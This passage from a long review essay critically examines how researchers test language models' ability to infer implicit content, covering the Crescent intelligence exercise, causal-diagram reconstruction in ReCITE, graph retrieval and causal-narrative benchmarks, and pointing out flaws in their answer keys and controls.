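| Relevant reports in clusters | 65.2 | 60 | 77 | 53 | 73 |
| Clusters and highlights | 68.9 | 75 | 70 | 47 | 75 |
| Clusters and notes | 69.1 | 70 | 88 | 47 | 72 |
| Clusters and connecting lines | 62.6 | 60 | 72 | 52 | 68 |
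| Named clusters | 75.9 | 72 | 19 | 100 | 95 |
| Named clusters, highlights and notes | 84.2 | 92 | 24 | 100 | 96 |

With all the reports and no help, GPT-4o scored about 11 points, the same as the lowest-scoring of the eight people in the earlier user study. Removing the irrelevant reports added nearly 4 points, and clustering the rest added another 6 or 7, which raised its average above the human average of 19. With the fullest workspace it averaged almost 28 points, and its best report scored 29.5, compared with 29 for the best person. Adding highlights, notes or lines to unnamed clusters changed the total by less than four percentage points, which could easily be chance with ten runs per condition.

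The comparison with people is loose. The eight participants had no access to this workspace and had to organise the documents themselves in Immersive Space to Think, a three-dimensional environment that *A Longitudinal Exploration of Sensemaking Strategies in Immersive Space to Think* (2022) examines for investigations that go on over time. Tang and colleagues also replaced the last five points of the participants' rubric, a subjective judgement of accuracy, with fixed criteria.

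### Aids that contain the answer

Tang and colleagues built the workspace from the answer key, which they disclose, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. One cluster in their sample prompt is named "NYSE", one of the three targets, and a note marks an FBI report as evidence that Ramazi is the main coordinator. The rubric gives 6 points for the targets, 3 for the coordinator and 9 for the other people, so 18 of the 33 points are for names that the fullest workspace supplies or marks. GPT-4o still had to put the people in the right subplots, but it could have earned a good part of its score by copying from the workspace.

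The columns of the table fit this explanation well. Once the clusters had names, the score for "where" rose from 53% to 100%, but the score for "when" fell from 77% to 19%. With the notes added, the "when" score was still only 24%, although the notes alone had raised it to 92%. In a sample report that GPT-4o wrote with the workspace, the attacks take place on 29 April, the day the ship should arrive and the day of the train reservations. According to the key, they are planned for nine o'clock on 30 April. Tang and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the cluster names, which supplied the targets, also led GPT-4o to date each attack by the arrival or departure in that cluster.

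The gain from unnamed clusters is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o's score rose from 45.5% to 65.2% even though it wasn't told what the clusters were about. The sample report also makes the inference that the evidence-tree system missed. It suggests that the Holland Queen could be carrying a "dirty bomb", after mentioning the arrests in the Netherlands, the traces of radioactive material and the crew member with explosives training. No highlight or note in the workspace appears to name the cargo. GPT-4o seems able to infer a hidden event when somebody has already collected the few relevant reports. But the hard part of Crescent is deciding which reports belong together, and in this test the grouping came from the key.

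The same team tried the method on a literature review, with a similar problem. They built a workspace from the categories and wording of a paragraph in a published survey, and found that GPT-4o then wrote something closer to that paragraph. Experimenters who supply the names of the nodes in a causal diagram also reveal part of the answer, though less of it.

A fair test would use workspaces made by analysts who don't know the solution. Their clusters would contain mistakes, and the test would show whether the model still does better with them than without them. A useful second control would group the same relevant reports at random. If these random clusters helped nearly as much as the correct ones, the benefit would come from breaking a long prompt into sections, not from the analyst's insight. A third control would use a plausible but wrong workspace to see whether the model notices the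 errors or writes them up convincingly.

*Space to Think as a Common Ground for Human-AI Sensemaking*, by North, Harden and colleagues, appears to come closest to the control with real analysts. They report that a "human-generated" workspace raised a model's average correctness from 11.0 to 19.5 points out of 30, but they don't name the model or say who made the workspace. "Human-generated" may not mean that analysts made it, because Tang and colleagues use the same phrase in their abstract for the workspace they made from the key. Several people worked on both papers, and the scores are nearly the same. Correctness rose from 37% to 65% here, and GPT-4o scored 34% without help and 65% with unnamed clusters in the other paper. This may well be an earlier version of the same experiment.

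Tang and colleagues' 2025 follow-up also lacks a fair control. It presents VIS-ReAct, which updates a report after a user changes the workspace. One call to GPT-4o mini interprets what the user meant by the change and plans the edits, and another carries them out. The researchers made 35 pairs of workspaces, each with ten documents, and compared VIS-ReAct with simply regenerating the report. VIS-ReAct had an F1 of 0.89 for changing the right paragraphs, compared with 0.86 for regeneration. It scored 0.61 for how well the new sentences reflected the user's changes, compared with 0.46 for regeneration.

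Neither score uses the answer key, so the system gets full credit for rewriting the right paragraph around a user's mistake, such as moving a report into the wrong cluster. Some of the 35 pairs contain no change, but these only test whether the system leaves the report alone. Tang and colleagues warn that a model can write a reasonable-looking report from a faulty workspace, and testing the system with a deliberately wrong workspace would measure that risk.

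GPT-4o also graded the reports in the 2024 experiment, answering a list of questions about each one and then marking its own answers against the rubric. All conditions had the same grader, so general leniency would not explain the differences between them. The grading could still favor the workspace, because reports written with it tend to repeat the answer key's terms, which a model judge may find easier to match than a correct inference in other words. A person could have graded a sample of the 110 reports in a few days, but the paper describes no such check.

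### Fixed steps on a ten-document plot

An experimenter can also structure the model's work without changing the documents. In a second condition of their ten-document experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 follow a fixed series of steps instead of choosing its own approach. The steps were based on how analysts and crowd workers proceed, and each produced an intermediate result. They counted an item as covered if GPT-4 conveyed the basic point, and as complete if it also included the details in the key.

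| | Facts covered | Complete | Hypotheses covered, of 15 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 17 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4, own approach | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4, fixed steps | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

With its own approach, GPT-4 did better at inference than at facts, whereas language models are usually seen as better at facts because they can copy them. This is partly because the prompt asked for hypotheses, and Li and colleagues counted its six facts from passing mentions. GPT-4 may have used other facts without citing them. With fixed steps, one of which was to extract facts, it covered three more facts and seven fewer hypotheses. So GPT-4 may not be consistently strong at either, and what it reports seems to depend a good deal on what the prompt asks it to produce.

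It is unclear why the steps reduced the number of hypotheses. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-4 mixed the steps together, extracting facts when it should have been selecting documents and forming hypotheses when it should have been extracting facts. It may therefore have formed a few hypotheses early and then collected facts to fit them. Alternatively, details may have been lost from one step to the next, much as one of the analyses reduced the deposited cheques to "financial ties". The paper doesn't include the intermediate results that would distinguish these explanations.

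The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. It used one plot and one model, and Li and colleagues mention no repeated runs, although the same prompt can produce quite different hypotheses each time. The fifteen hypotheses also aren't independent tests, since a model that misses the link between two people will probably miss whatever depends on it. The gap shrinks if only complete hypotheses count, and the remaining differences are too small to rank the three methods.

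Li and colleagues suggest having people collect the facts and the model propose hypotheses. The unnamed clusters in the Crescent experiment roughly imitate this arrangement, with the answer key used in place of people.

### Guiding questions about a book's characters

A question can direct a model's attention without containing the answer. *Think Before you Write* (Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller, 2026) tested this on whole novels and plays. The task was to write a one-paragraph description of a character, which was compared with one from a literature website or similar source. Qwen-3-8b, a small open model, first went through the book in chunks and wrote questions about the character's role, relationships, personality and part in events. It gave each question a brief answer with a sentence or two of explanation. The questions and answers then went into the prompt where a reasoning model's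 own working would normally go.

The main score is an F1 for facts. Models extract the facts from both descriptions and check how many facts in each are supported by the other. When Qwen read up to 128,000 tokens of a book at once, the guiding questions raised this score from 17.0 to 19.3 out of 100. The questions made almost no difference when Qwen described each chunk separately and merged the results (20.0 without questions and 19.8 with them). They lowered the score from 17.6 to 16.8 when Qwen updated a single description as it read.

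Qwen's built-in reasoning lowered most scores slightly. On a set of novels from 2022 and 2023, the fact score fell from 22.2 to 18.1 in the 128,000-token condition. So longer reasoning does not automatically help a model of this size describe a character.

As an upper bound, Papoudakis and colleagues gave Qwen questions and answers taken directly from the reference descriptions, which raised its fact score on the validation books from 15.2 to 44.8. When Qwen answered the questions from the book itself, the score was only 15.3, even after training to improve the questions. The format was the same in both cases, so nearly all of the gain came from having the reference answers. The Crescent workspace lacks a comparison of this kind, and its 84.2% is best read as an upper bound too.

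Even when the prompt included the answers from the key, Qwen scored below 50. Accurate descriptions of a character can differ widely, and the model loses points for stating a true fact that the reference omits. Only about 15% of the trained model's question-and-answer pairs matched the reference, but many of the others may have been true.

These scores are also hard to interpret because a model can evidently describe a well-known character from memory, without inferring anything from the text. Given only the title and the character's name, GPT-4.1 mini scored 17.4 on the older books, slightly more than Qwen did after reading up to 128,000 tokens of the text. On the recent novels, GPT-4.1 mini scored only 10.0 without the text.

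None of the scores separates what a book states about a character from what it implies, so the modest gains could come entirely from explicit content. A count of facts, for example, includes a man's profession and his concealed jealousy in the same total. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that automatic metrics don't capture implied traits well.

### Retrieval through a graph

Graph-based retrieval is meant to find clues that similarity search misses. A program first builds a network of the people, places and objects in the text and the relationships between them. To answer a question, it starts from the items mentioned in the question and follows the links. In Crescent, a search for the Holland Queen could lead to Hans Pakes, who works on the ship, and from him to the man in New York who keeps calling him.

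This can bring distant passages together, but a graph built from explicit statements contains only explicit links. No report connects the storage unit to the ship, so the graph will not connect them either. The model that reads the passages still has to infer what happened.

No published experiment appears to score graph-based retrieval separately on implicit content, though some come fairly close. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) divides its questions into types, including fact retrieval and complex reasoning. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, the graph-based method HippoRAG2 had an accuracy of 55% on fact retrieval and 50% on complex reasoning. But a complex question may only require combining facts that the text states outright, so the second figure doesn't measure performance on implicit content.

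*Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieval methods on 5,010 questions about 151 screenplays. GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly with ordinary retrieval, between 40% and 51% with four graph-based or tool-using alternatives, and 70% with the team's own system. That system records events and interactions, groups them into episodes, and predicts which episodes cause, precede or elaborate on others. Some of those causal links may be implicit in the screenplay, so the system may do part of the inference before anyone asks a question. Unlike the Crescent workspace, it does this from the text, without the key.

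Its other advantages, such as several rounds of searching and short instructions on how to check the evidence, could also explain the gain. On children's stories, which are much shorter, it scored 88% with GPT-5.5, and LightRAG, a simpler graph method, scored 89%. Those stories come from FairytaleQA, which labels each question's answer as explicit or implicit. The main results combine the two types, but the labels would allow the methods to be compared on implicit questions alone.

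Detective novels are a more demanding test, because questions about them often depend on clues whose meaning the author hides. *Beyond Linear Context* (Fu, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 234 multiple-choice questions about thirty such novels. The model answered 53.8% correctly with the best graph-based method, 51.7% with ordinary retrieval, and 40.2% from the questions alone. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the graph methods was significantly better than any of the alternatives. The best one also used keyword and similarity searches, and Fu chose it while looking at results on the same novels, so its two-point lead may overstate the graph's benefit.

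Fu puts much of the blame on the graphs, but better coverage did not come with better answers. Two different programs built the graphs. One set covered only 16% of the paragraphs that annotators had marked as clues and the other covered 73%, yet the best method scored 54% with the first set and 53% with the second. The comparison is rough because the two sets belong to different novels, but another of Fu's measurements points the same way. Fu gave the model every marked clue paragraph in a version of the test designed to cancel out its sensitivity to the order of the options. The model still answered only 47% to 62% of the questions correctly, depending on which option was right, so finding the clues is at most half of the problem for a model of this size.

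## Rebuilding causal diagrams from research papers

A written solution is hard to use as an answer key because the sentence that names the hidden cargo is a small part of a long text. A causal diagram is easier to score because it consists of separate claims that a grader can check one by one. Each node is a variable, such as rainfall or farm income, and each edge is an arrow from a cause to its effect. For a test called ReCITE, Saklad and colleagues collected 292 research papers whose authors had drawn such a diagram, removed the diagram, and asked models to rebuild it from the text.

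In the revised version of their paper (2026), the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with an F1 of 0.535. They conclude that models struggle to infer causes from real-world text. The scores show that a model seldom reproduces a paper's diagram, but it is less clear that they show poor inference. A paper usually discusses many more variables than its diagram has room for, and two competent readers may choose different ones.

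The invented passage that Saklad and colleagues use to introduce the task already has this problem. In it, athletes spend extra time at a training facility, coaches notice better attitudes during warm-ups, and competition results beat expectations. In the answer key, practice improves both confidence and performance, and confidence also improves performance. The passage states none of these links, so all three are implicit. But it also allows a reader to conclude that the better attitudes made the athletes train more.

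### Copying the diagrams and cleaning the text

To build ReCITE, Saklad and colleagues searched two open-access publishers, MDPI and PLOS, for the phrase "causal loop diagram". These diagrams come from system dynamics, a method for modelling how complex systems change over time. From 646 candidate papers, the researchers kept the ones with a single legible diagram. They dropped papers whose diagrams came out of workshops, because those texts give too little detail to identify the diagram. The remaining diagrams average 25 nodes and 37 edges, the largest has 140 nodes, and about 90% contain at least one feedback loop. Environmental science and engineering each account for about a fifth of the papers.

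Vision models hallucinated too often to be suitable, so twenty economics undergraduates copied the diagrams into lists of causes and effects for extra credit. A second annotator then copied 37 of the diagrams again, missing 22 of the 879 edges and adding 5 (F1 = 0.984). More than half of the missed edges were in one diagram.

So the lists are faithful copies, but the check doesn't cover whether a reader could infer the edges from the text. Even a perfect copy can include an edge that is never discussed in the text.

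The model Mistral Small converted each paper to plain text, leaving out the figures, references and appendices. OpenAI's o3-mini then cut passages that gave the diagram away, such as a table listing every edge, so that a model couldn't copy the answer. Its instructions were to keep general discussion of the causal relationships but cut explicit references to the diagram's variables and feedback loops. This probably also removed some of the plainest causal statements, so an edge stated outright in the published paper may be implicit or absent in the version that the models read.

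The prompt gives the model the exact number of nodes to use, because the same paper could support a sketch with five nodes or a detailed diagram with fifty. The prompt does not give the names of the nodes or the number of edges.

### What counts as a correct edge

The model judge, DeepSeek v3.2, grades each edge in a model's diagram twice, once against the key and once against the text, which may state the relationship or only give grounds to infer it. The higher grade counts, and an edge with no match in the key and no support in the text scores zero. Precision is the average of these grades. Recall depends only on the key, so a well-supported edge that the paper's authors did not draw raises precision but not recall. The headline F1 pools nodes and edges, and nodes are easier than edges.

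Saklad and colleagues also report a stricter score, which ignores the text and counts an edge as correct only if it matches one in the answer key. The table shows both kinds of score for seven of the ten models.

| Model | F1, nodes and edges | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.297 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.253 |
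| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.460 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.226 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.432 | 0.730 | 0.209 | 0.213 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.386 | 0.686 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The ranking of the models is fairly reliable, since different judges and both scoring rules mostly agree on it, but the scores themselves are less certain. When DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the same large set of diagrams, their scores were about 0.12 apart on average. The paper's captions are inconsistent about which judge gives higher scores, so with the other judge, Opus might have scored nearer 0.41 or 0.66.

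Training a model to reason seems to help a little. QwQ 32B, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B, did better than Qwen on every measure in the table. Longer reasoning on a given paper made less difference. Opus scored 0.50 on the quarter of papers where it reasoned least and 0.58 on the quarter where it reasoned most, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

Length did not hurt the models' performance here, though it seems to have done so with the Crescent files. In the first version of the study (2025), which tested five older models, scores on the longest quarter of the papers differed from those on the shortest quarter by −0.01 to +0.06. This may be because longer papers tend to mention more of the nodes. A research paper also has one subject throughout, whereas an intelligence exercise includes reports unrelated to the plot.

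Having the papers in their training data doesn't seem to have raised the models' scores either. Saklad and colleagues compared three models' scores on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 did slightly better on the newer papers and Qwen 2.5 32B did slightly worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They did not run this check on Opus or GPT 5.2, whose training data extend into 2025. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, but all the experiments together cost less than $1,000, so testing a current model would be cheap.

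### Grain in the Qinba Mountains

Saklad and colleagues look closely at a paper on livelihood efficiency in the Qinba Mountains of central China. In part of its diagram, annual precipitation, annual sunshine hours and the area of arable land all affect a county's total grain output. The text comes close to stating these effects. It describes land and climate as the basic conditions for farming, and gives this as the reason for choosing sunshine, precipitation and arable land to represent a county's natural capital.

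DeepSeek R1 left both climate variables out of its diagram. It kept arable land but connected it to cash crops instead of grain, on the grounds that farmers with less land might switch to cash crops. It also drew an edge between flexible loans and cash crops. In this part of the diagram, it recovered one of the four nodes and none of the three edges.

The text states most of the answer, so this is not a failure to infer something unstated. R1's reasoning even lists precipitation among the constants in the paper's model. That may be why R1 left it out, since a variable that never changes adds little to a diagram of how changes spread. The paper's diagram includes it anyway. R1 found the relevant fact but judged its importance differently, much as a model in the earlier Holland Queen case reported the suspicious facts about the ship but drew no conclusion from them.

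The example comes from a model released in January 2025, and Saklad and colleagues chose it to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often the better models miss something that a paper nearly states. The averages suggest that they often do. DeepSeek R1 labeled 87.7% of the nodes in the diagrams as mentioned in the papers, but Opus recovered only 60% of the nodes under the strict rule. Even if the text mentions every node that Opus recovered, Opus missed more than a quarter of all nodes despite their appearing in the text.

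### Giving the models the names of the nodes

A model can fail at this task by choosing the wrong variables or by connecting the right ones incorrectly. To separate the two, Saklad and colleagues gave models the names of all the variables and asked only for the links between them. In the 2025 version, with the names supplied, DeepSeek R1's F1 rose from 0.477 to 0.502 and o3-mini's from 0.415 to 0.459, while Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B lost a few hundredths. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning rather than identifying the variables.

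The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well. The scores without names combine nodes and edges and include credit for support in the text. The scores with names count only edges in the key. R1's slight gain therefore came on a much harder test. Saklad and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are not directly comparable, but they treat the results as agreeing.

The strict scores in the revised version allow a fairer comparison because they also count only edges in the key. The table shows edge precision.

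| Model | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.277 | 0.513 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.272 | 0.485 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.228 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| Edges drawn at random | – | 0.131 |

Precision nearly doubled for the two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, and rose only slightly for Qwen and Llama. So much of the difficulty for R1 and QwQ seems to be guessing which variables the paper's diagram includes. Qwen and Llama have more trouble connecting the variables once they have them.

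This comparison is also rough, because the figures come from two versions of the study, and a judge matched the edges in the first column while a program matched those in the second. R1's gain in F1 looks even larger, from 0.226 to 0.502, but the recall behind it is suspicious. Random edges get a recall of 0.379 and a precision of 0.131, which should be about equal unless the random diagrams contain roughly three times as many edges as the answer key.

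Even when R1 is given the names, its diagram is still far from the authors' diagram, because about half of the edges it draws are not in the key. Some of those edges may be mistakes, while others may be relationships that the paper supports but its authors chose not to draw. The scoring program can't distinguish the two.

### What the explicitness score measures

DeepSeek R1 scored lower on papers that left more of the causal diagram implicit. Its F1 was 0.57 on papers whose text leaves out fewer than a tenth of the nodes, and 0.31 on papers whose text leaves out more than half. The revised version also reports a fall of about half between the most and least explicit papers. In the 2025 version, Saklad and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that models have particular trouble inferring information from the text.

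DeepSeek R1 labelled each node as explicit if the text mentions it or a synonym, implicit if the text mentions it only indirectly, and absent if the text does not mention it. The main explicitness score is the share of nodes that are explicit or implicit, so a low score means that many nodes are absent, and a paper that only hints at every node would count as fully explicit.

Much of the gradient therefore follows from arithmetic. Suppose the text omits half of the nodes, and the edges are spread evenly among all the nodes. A careful reader can recover half of the nodes but only about a quarter of the edges, because recovering an edge requires knowing both of the nodes it connects. A model that was equally good at inference on every paper would still lose a large part of its score on such a paper.

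The revised version also reports a stricter score that counts only explicit nodes. Models still do better on papers that mention more of their nodes explicitly. But a low score can mean many implicit nodes, many absent ones or both, so the stricter score can't show that implicit nodes are the problem either.

Saklad and colleagues write that every model does worse under the strict definition than under the lenient one, and that they expected this. The opposite would be more natural. A paper with 40% explicit, 50% implicit and 10% absent nodes scores 90% on the lenient definition but 40% on the strict one, which groups it with papers that may lack most of their nodes altogether. It ought to be easier than those papers. If models really do worse, implicit nodes may be as hard for them as absent ones, which would be an important finding. The result could also be an accident of a few unusual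 papers at the low end.

A direct analysis would compare how often a model recovers explicit, implicit and absent nodes. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, though the data for it exist. *ReCast*, Saklad's online page for the test under its former name, provides the label of every node and the model responses from the 2025 version.

Even that would leave out the edges, which require most of the inference. R1 was told to call a node explicit if the text mentions the concept anywhere, whether or not the text connects it to anything. If a text mentions rainfall and grain but never states that one affects the other, both nodes count as explicit although the edge between them is implicit. When an edge is missing from the key, the judge records whether the text states it or only implies it, but the paper adds the two kinds together, so readers can't tell how many of the models' edges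 required inference.

The labels do help estimate how much of the low recall absent content could explain. About 12% of the nodes are absent. If they have as many connections as the others, around 23% of the edges have at least one absent end, and a perfect reader could still recover roughly three quarters of them. Opus recovered 28% of the edges under the strict rule, so most of the edges it missed must connect variables that the text at least hints at.

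### One key for several valid diagrams

Opus's strict scores imply that it draws about 30 edges for an average paper, against 37 in the key. Around 10 of its edges match the key. Another 16 or 17 have support in the text but no match in the key, and three or four have neither. It misses about 27 of the key's edges. These figures are rough, but they fit the direct count by Saklad and colleagues, which averages 47 extra, missing and reversed edges for Opus.

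Across the ten models, between 17% and 33% of the edges match the key. The share with some support ranges from 66.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only four models reach 85%. These figures slightly overstate support because they include every edge that matches the key, even if the text contains no grounds for it. When an edge matches, the model almost never reverses cause and effect, and reversed edges make up about 1% of the total or less.

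Saklad and colleagues read these results as a failure to identify the correct relationships, where "correct" means the ones that a paper's authors chose to draw. If a paper supports a hundred causal statements and its authors drew 37, a second diagram with 30 well-supported edges could easily share only ten with theirs. Saklad and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they give models the number of nodes on the grounds that a text has several valid levels of detail. But a text also has several valid selections at the same level of detail, and the number of nodes doesn't indicate which one the authors made.

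Opus's main recall score, which gives extra weight to edges that the judge considers central, is 0.305, barely above its unweighted recall of 0.283. This is some evidence of a real weakness, because models that only chose different side issues should still recover most of the central edges. It isn't decisive, since the weighted score also penalizes imprecise matches, which could hide a better result on the central edges.

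Human readers could settle the matter, but Saklad and colleagues tested only one, an economist who drew a diagram from the Qinba Mountains paper. The economist included precipitation, sunshine and arable land, all of which R1 had dropped or misconnected. But the economist's arrows lead to total household income, whereas those in the original diagram lead to grain output and from there to the county's GDP. Saklad and colleagues accept this as a valid simplification and conclude that the task is feasible for an expert.

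The economist clearly did better than R1 on the climate variables. But the economist replaced grain output with household income, which is not just a broader name for it, so a strict grader could mark all three edges wrong. R1 also replaced grain output, and Saklad and colleagues count that change as an error. They present only part of the economist's diagram and don't score it, so the case mostly shows that a competent reader of the same text can produce a noticeably different diagram.

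A comparison with human experts is still missing, and making one would be slow but not complicated. Several experts would each rebuild a few dozen of the diagrams, and the same judge would score them by the same rules. If the experts matched about a third of the edges in the papers' own diagrams, Opus would already be reading these papers about as well as people do, but if they matched two thirds, it would be reading them less well. It would also help to have the judge check each model's edges against a different paper from the same field. If many still appeared to be supported, the high precision would reflect general knowledge about farming or public health more than a reading of the text.

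An earlier experiment had the same difficulty with a different kind of answer key. *Generative AI for Systems Thinking* (Giabbanelli and Witkowicz, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to extract causal maps from policy documents on two topics and compared them with maps people had made on the same topics. GPT-3.5 found the relevant concepts accurately but sometimes reversed cause and effect, and its maps only partly resembled the human ones. The reversals are clear errors, and the later models in ReCITE almost never make them. The partial resemblance is harder to interpret without knowing how closely one person's map resembles another's.

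Models can also be tested without a reference diagram. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, have language models infer the unstated events between a cause and an effect described in a text. They check the inferred links against a database of 1,560 causal pairs that scientists have validated. This check accepts any valid route from cause to effect that the database covers. But it can only confirm that a link holds in general. If a text about a failed harvest strongly suggested that pests were to blame, a chain of events that runs through drought would still pass.

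## Short narratives that leave the cause to the reader

A long research paper supports many valid causal diagrams, so it is hard to tell whether a model that draws an unexpected diagram has misread the paper. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing a very short story that fits only one diagram. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested models on such stories and found that they often made mistakes when the story mentioned an effect before its cause or contradicted common knowledge. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) revises the experiment and adds newer models, including a reasoning model that does much better.

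These stories state every direct cause outright, with phrases such as "led to" or "because of", and leave only the indirect causes implicit. Most errors are therefore failures to read stated causes correctly or to connect them. Fewer experiments have used short texts whose causes are really unstated, and their results are more mixed.

### Stories made from causal chains

In a causal chain, each event causes the next. For the synthetic stories, a model invented unrelated events, and the researchers linked 4 to 20 of them into a chain. The model then wrote one sentence for each link. Each sentence had to make clear that the second event would not have happened without the first. Other stories used chains of 3 to 9 events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from web pages. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for some of these ("semi-synthetic"), and the researchers joined sentences from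 the original web pages for the rest ("real-world").

The tested model then read the story and answered yes-or-no questions about whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly. Most of the results are for GPT-4o, with further tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. The researchers tried asking the questions alone, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with worked examples.

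People find the stories easy. Pairs of graduate students received the names of the events and rebuilt the chain. Both students got it exactly right for 98.0% of the synthetic stories and 97.3% of each of the other two kinds.

### One story in two orders

One of the chains is art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser. GPT-4o wrote a backward story for it that goes roughly like this:

> The charity fundraiser could go ahead because the wine tasting had brought in generous patrons. The wine tasting took place because the art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated crowd.

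A forward version would be:

> The art exhibition drew a sophisticated crowd, which led to a wine tasting. The wine tasting brought in generous patrons, who made a charity fundraiser possible.

Both versions state the same two causes and imply that the exhibition indirectly caused the fundraiser. A model that treats the event mentioned first as the cause will get the forward version right without inferring the causal chain. In the backward version, it will answer that the fundraiser led to the exhibition, even though the word "because" appears in both sentences.

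GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on backward ones. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference. In the 2024 version, Yamin and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy on backward stories as close to random at every length, so length can't be the main cause. But in the revised version, accuracy on backward stories and on stories that contradict common knowledge tends to fall as the chain grows, although Yamin and colleagues show this only in charts. Even the longest synthetic chain has only 19 links, so its story is far shorter than the text these models can take in at once.

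GPT-4o did somewhat worse on stories with more complicated causal structures than on simple chains, but the drop was much smaller than for backward stories. These stories contain a cause with two effects, such as heavy rain that both floods the streets and cuts the power, or an effect with two causes, such as a traffic jam that results from the flooding and the power cut.

The order in which a text presents cause and effect seems to matter more when the causal relationship is implicit. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports tests of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Some of them did significantly worse when the text placed the effect before the cause, especially if it didn't state the relationship between them.

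### Stories that contradict common knowledge

Yamin and colleagues created stories that contradict common knowledge by asking the model for pairs of events in which the first causes the opposite of its normal effect. They then arranged the events so that the unlikely effect happens in the story. In one example, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking. When asked whether the job led to greater happiness, a model should answer yes, because the question is about this story.

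GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally got such questions wrong. Yamin and colleagues report that the models sometimes acknowledged that the story contained the link but rejected it because "it is not logical and counter-intuitive". The prompt included instructions to ignore outside information and accept illogical relationships.

For the CauseNet stories, the researchers asked each model which causal links it considered atypical. The models picked out about 5% of the links, such as an indirect one from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices. All of the stories in this test tell events in the order they happen, so the order effect can't influence the results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

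| Model and stories | Link fits common knowledge? | Plain question | Step by step | Chain written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, semi-synthetic | Yes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| | No | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, real-world | Yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| | No | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semi-synthetic | Yes | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| | No | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real-world | Yes | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
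| | No | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

On the synthetic stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the Llama models when the story contradicted what they had learned in training. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned more that they have to set aside. The table supports this only in part, because GPT-4o loses more accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B when a link is atypical but still scores slightly higher.

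The semi-synthetic rows are better evidence, because the real-world stories sometimes lack the causal link given in the answer key. One real-world story combines a sentence about a bully whose anger comes from rejection with another about a lender who rejects an application because of bad credit. According to the key, bankruptcy caused the anger. But the sentences are about different people and different kinds of rejection, so a reader could reasonably say it didn't. This story isn't in the table because it is told in reverse order. The researchers made the forward stories the same way, though, so some of GPT-4o's "errors" on those may be correct readings.

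### Writing out the chain first

In the most successful method, shown in the last column of the table, the model first writes out the whole causal chain, and a program then reads the answer from it. On stories with atypical links, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.2% to 98.7% for semi-synthetic stories and from 52.1% to 93.2% for real-world ones. On backward synthetic stories, the method did about 50% better than the others and matched its own performance on forward stories.

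The aid worked only when the model did not answer the questions itself. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own chain and a backward story and asked the same yes-or-no questions, the improvement disappeared, even though the prompt explained that each item in the chain causes every later item. In the 2024 version, writing out the chain had not helped GPT-4 with backward stories, so this part of the result may depend on the model or the exact set-up.

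Some of the large gain on atypical links also probably comes from the prompt ruling out the wrong answer rather than from better reading. For the CauseNet stories, the prompt named all the events and instructed the model to arrange every one of them in a single chain. This reveals that all the events are causally connected and leaves only their order to work out. A model that treats stress as unable to cause happiness can answer no to a direct question about the link, but it can't leave the link out of the chain. Its only alternative is to put happiness before stress, which nothing in the story suggests.

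The comparison would be fairer if the model were told that the events form one chain before it answered the yes-or-no questions, or if it could leave events unconnected when it drew the diagram. People would also need to answer the yes-or-no questions. The graduate students only rebuilt the chains, so their 97% or 98% is comparable only with the last column of the table.

This objection is weaker for backward stories, because order is what the model gets wrong when it answers directly. GPT-4o could evidently recover the right order and then fail to use it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap between models' internal activity and their answers. They used causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe recovered the right answer about 97% of the time,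 while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time. A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the model "knew" the answer. But it is a good reason not to treat a wrong yes or no as proof that the model failed to follow the text.

### Ordinary stories with unstated causes

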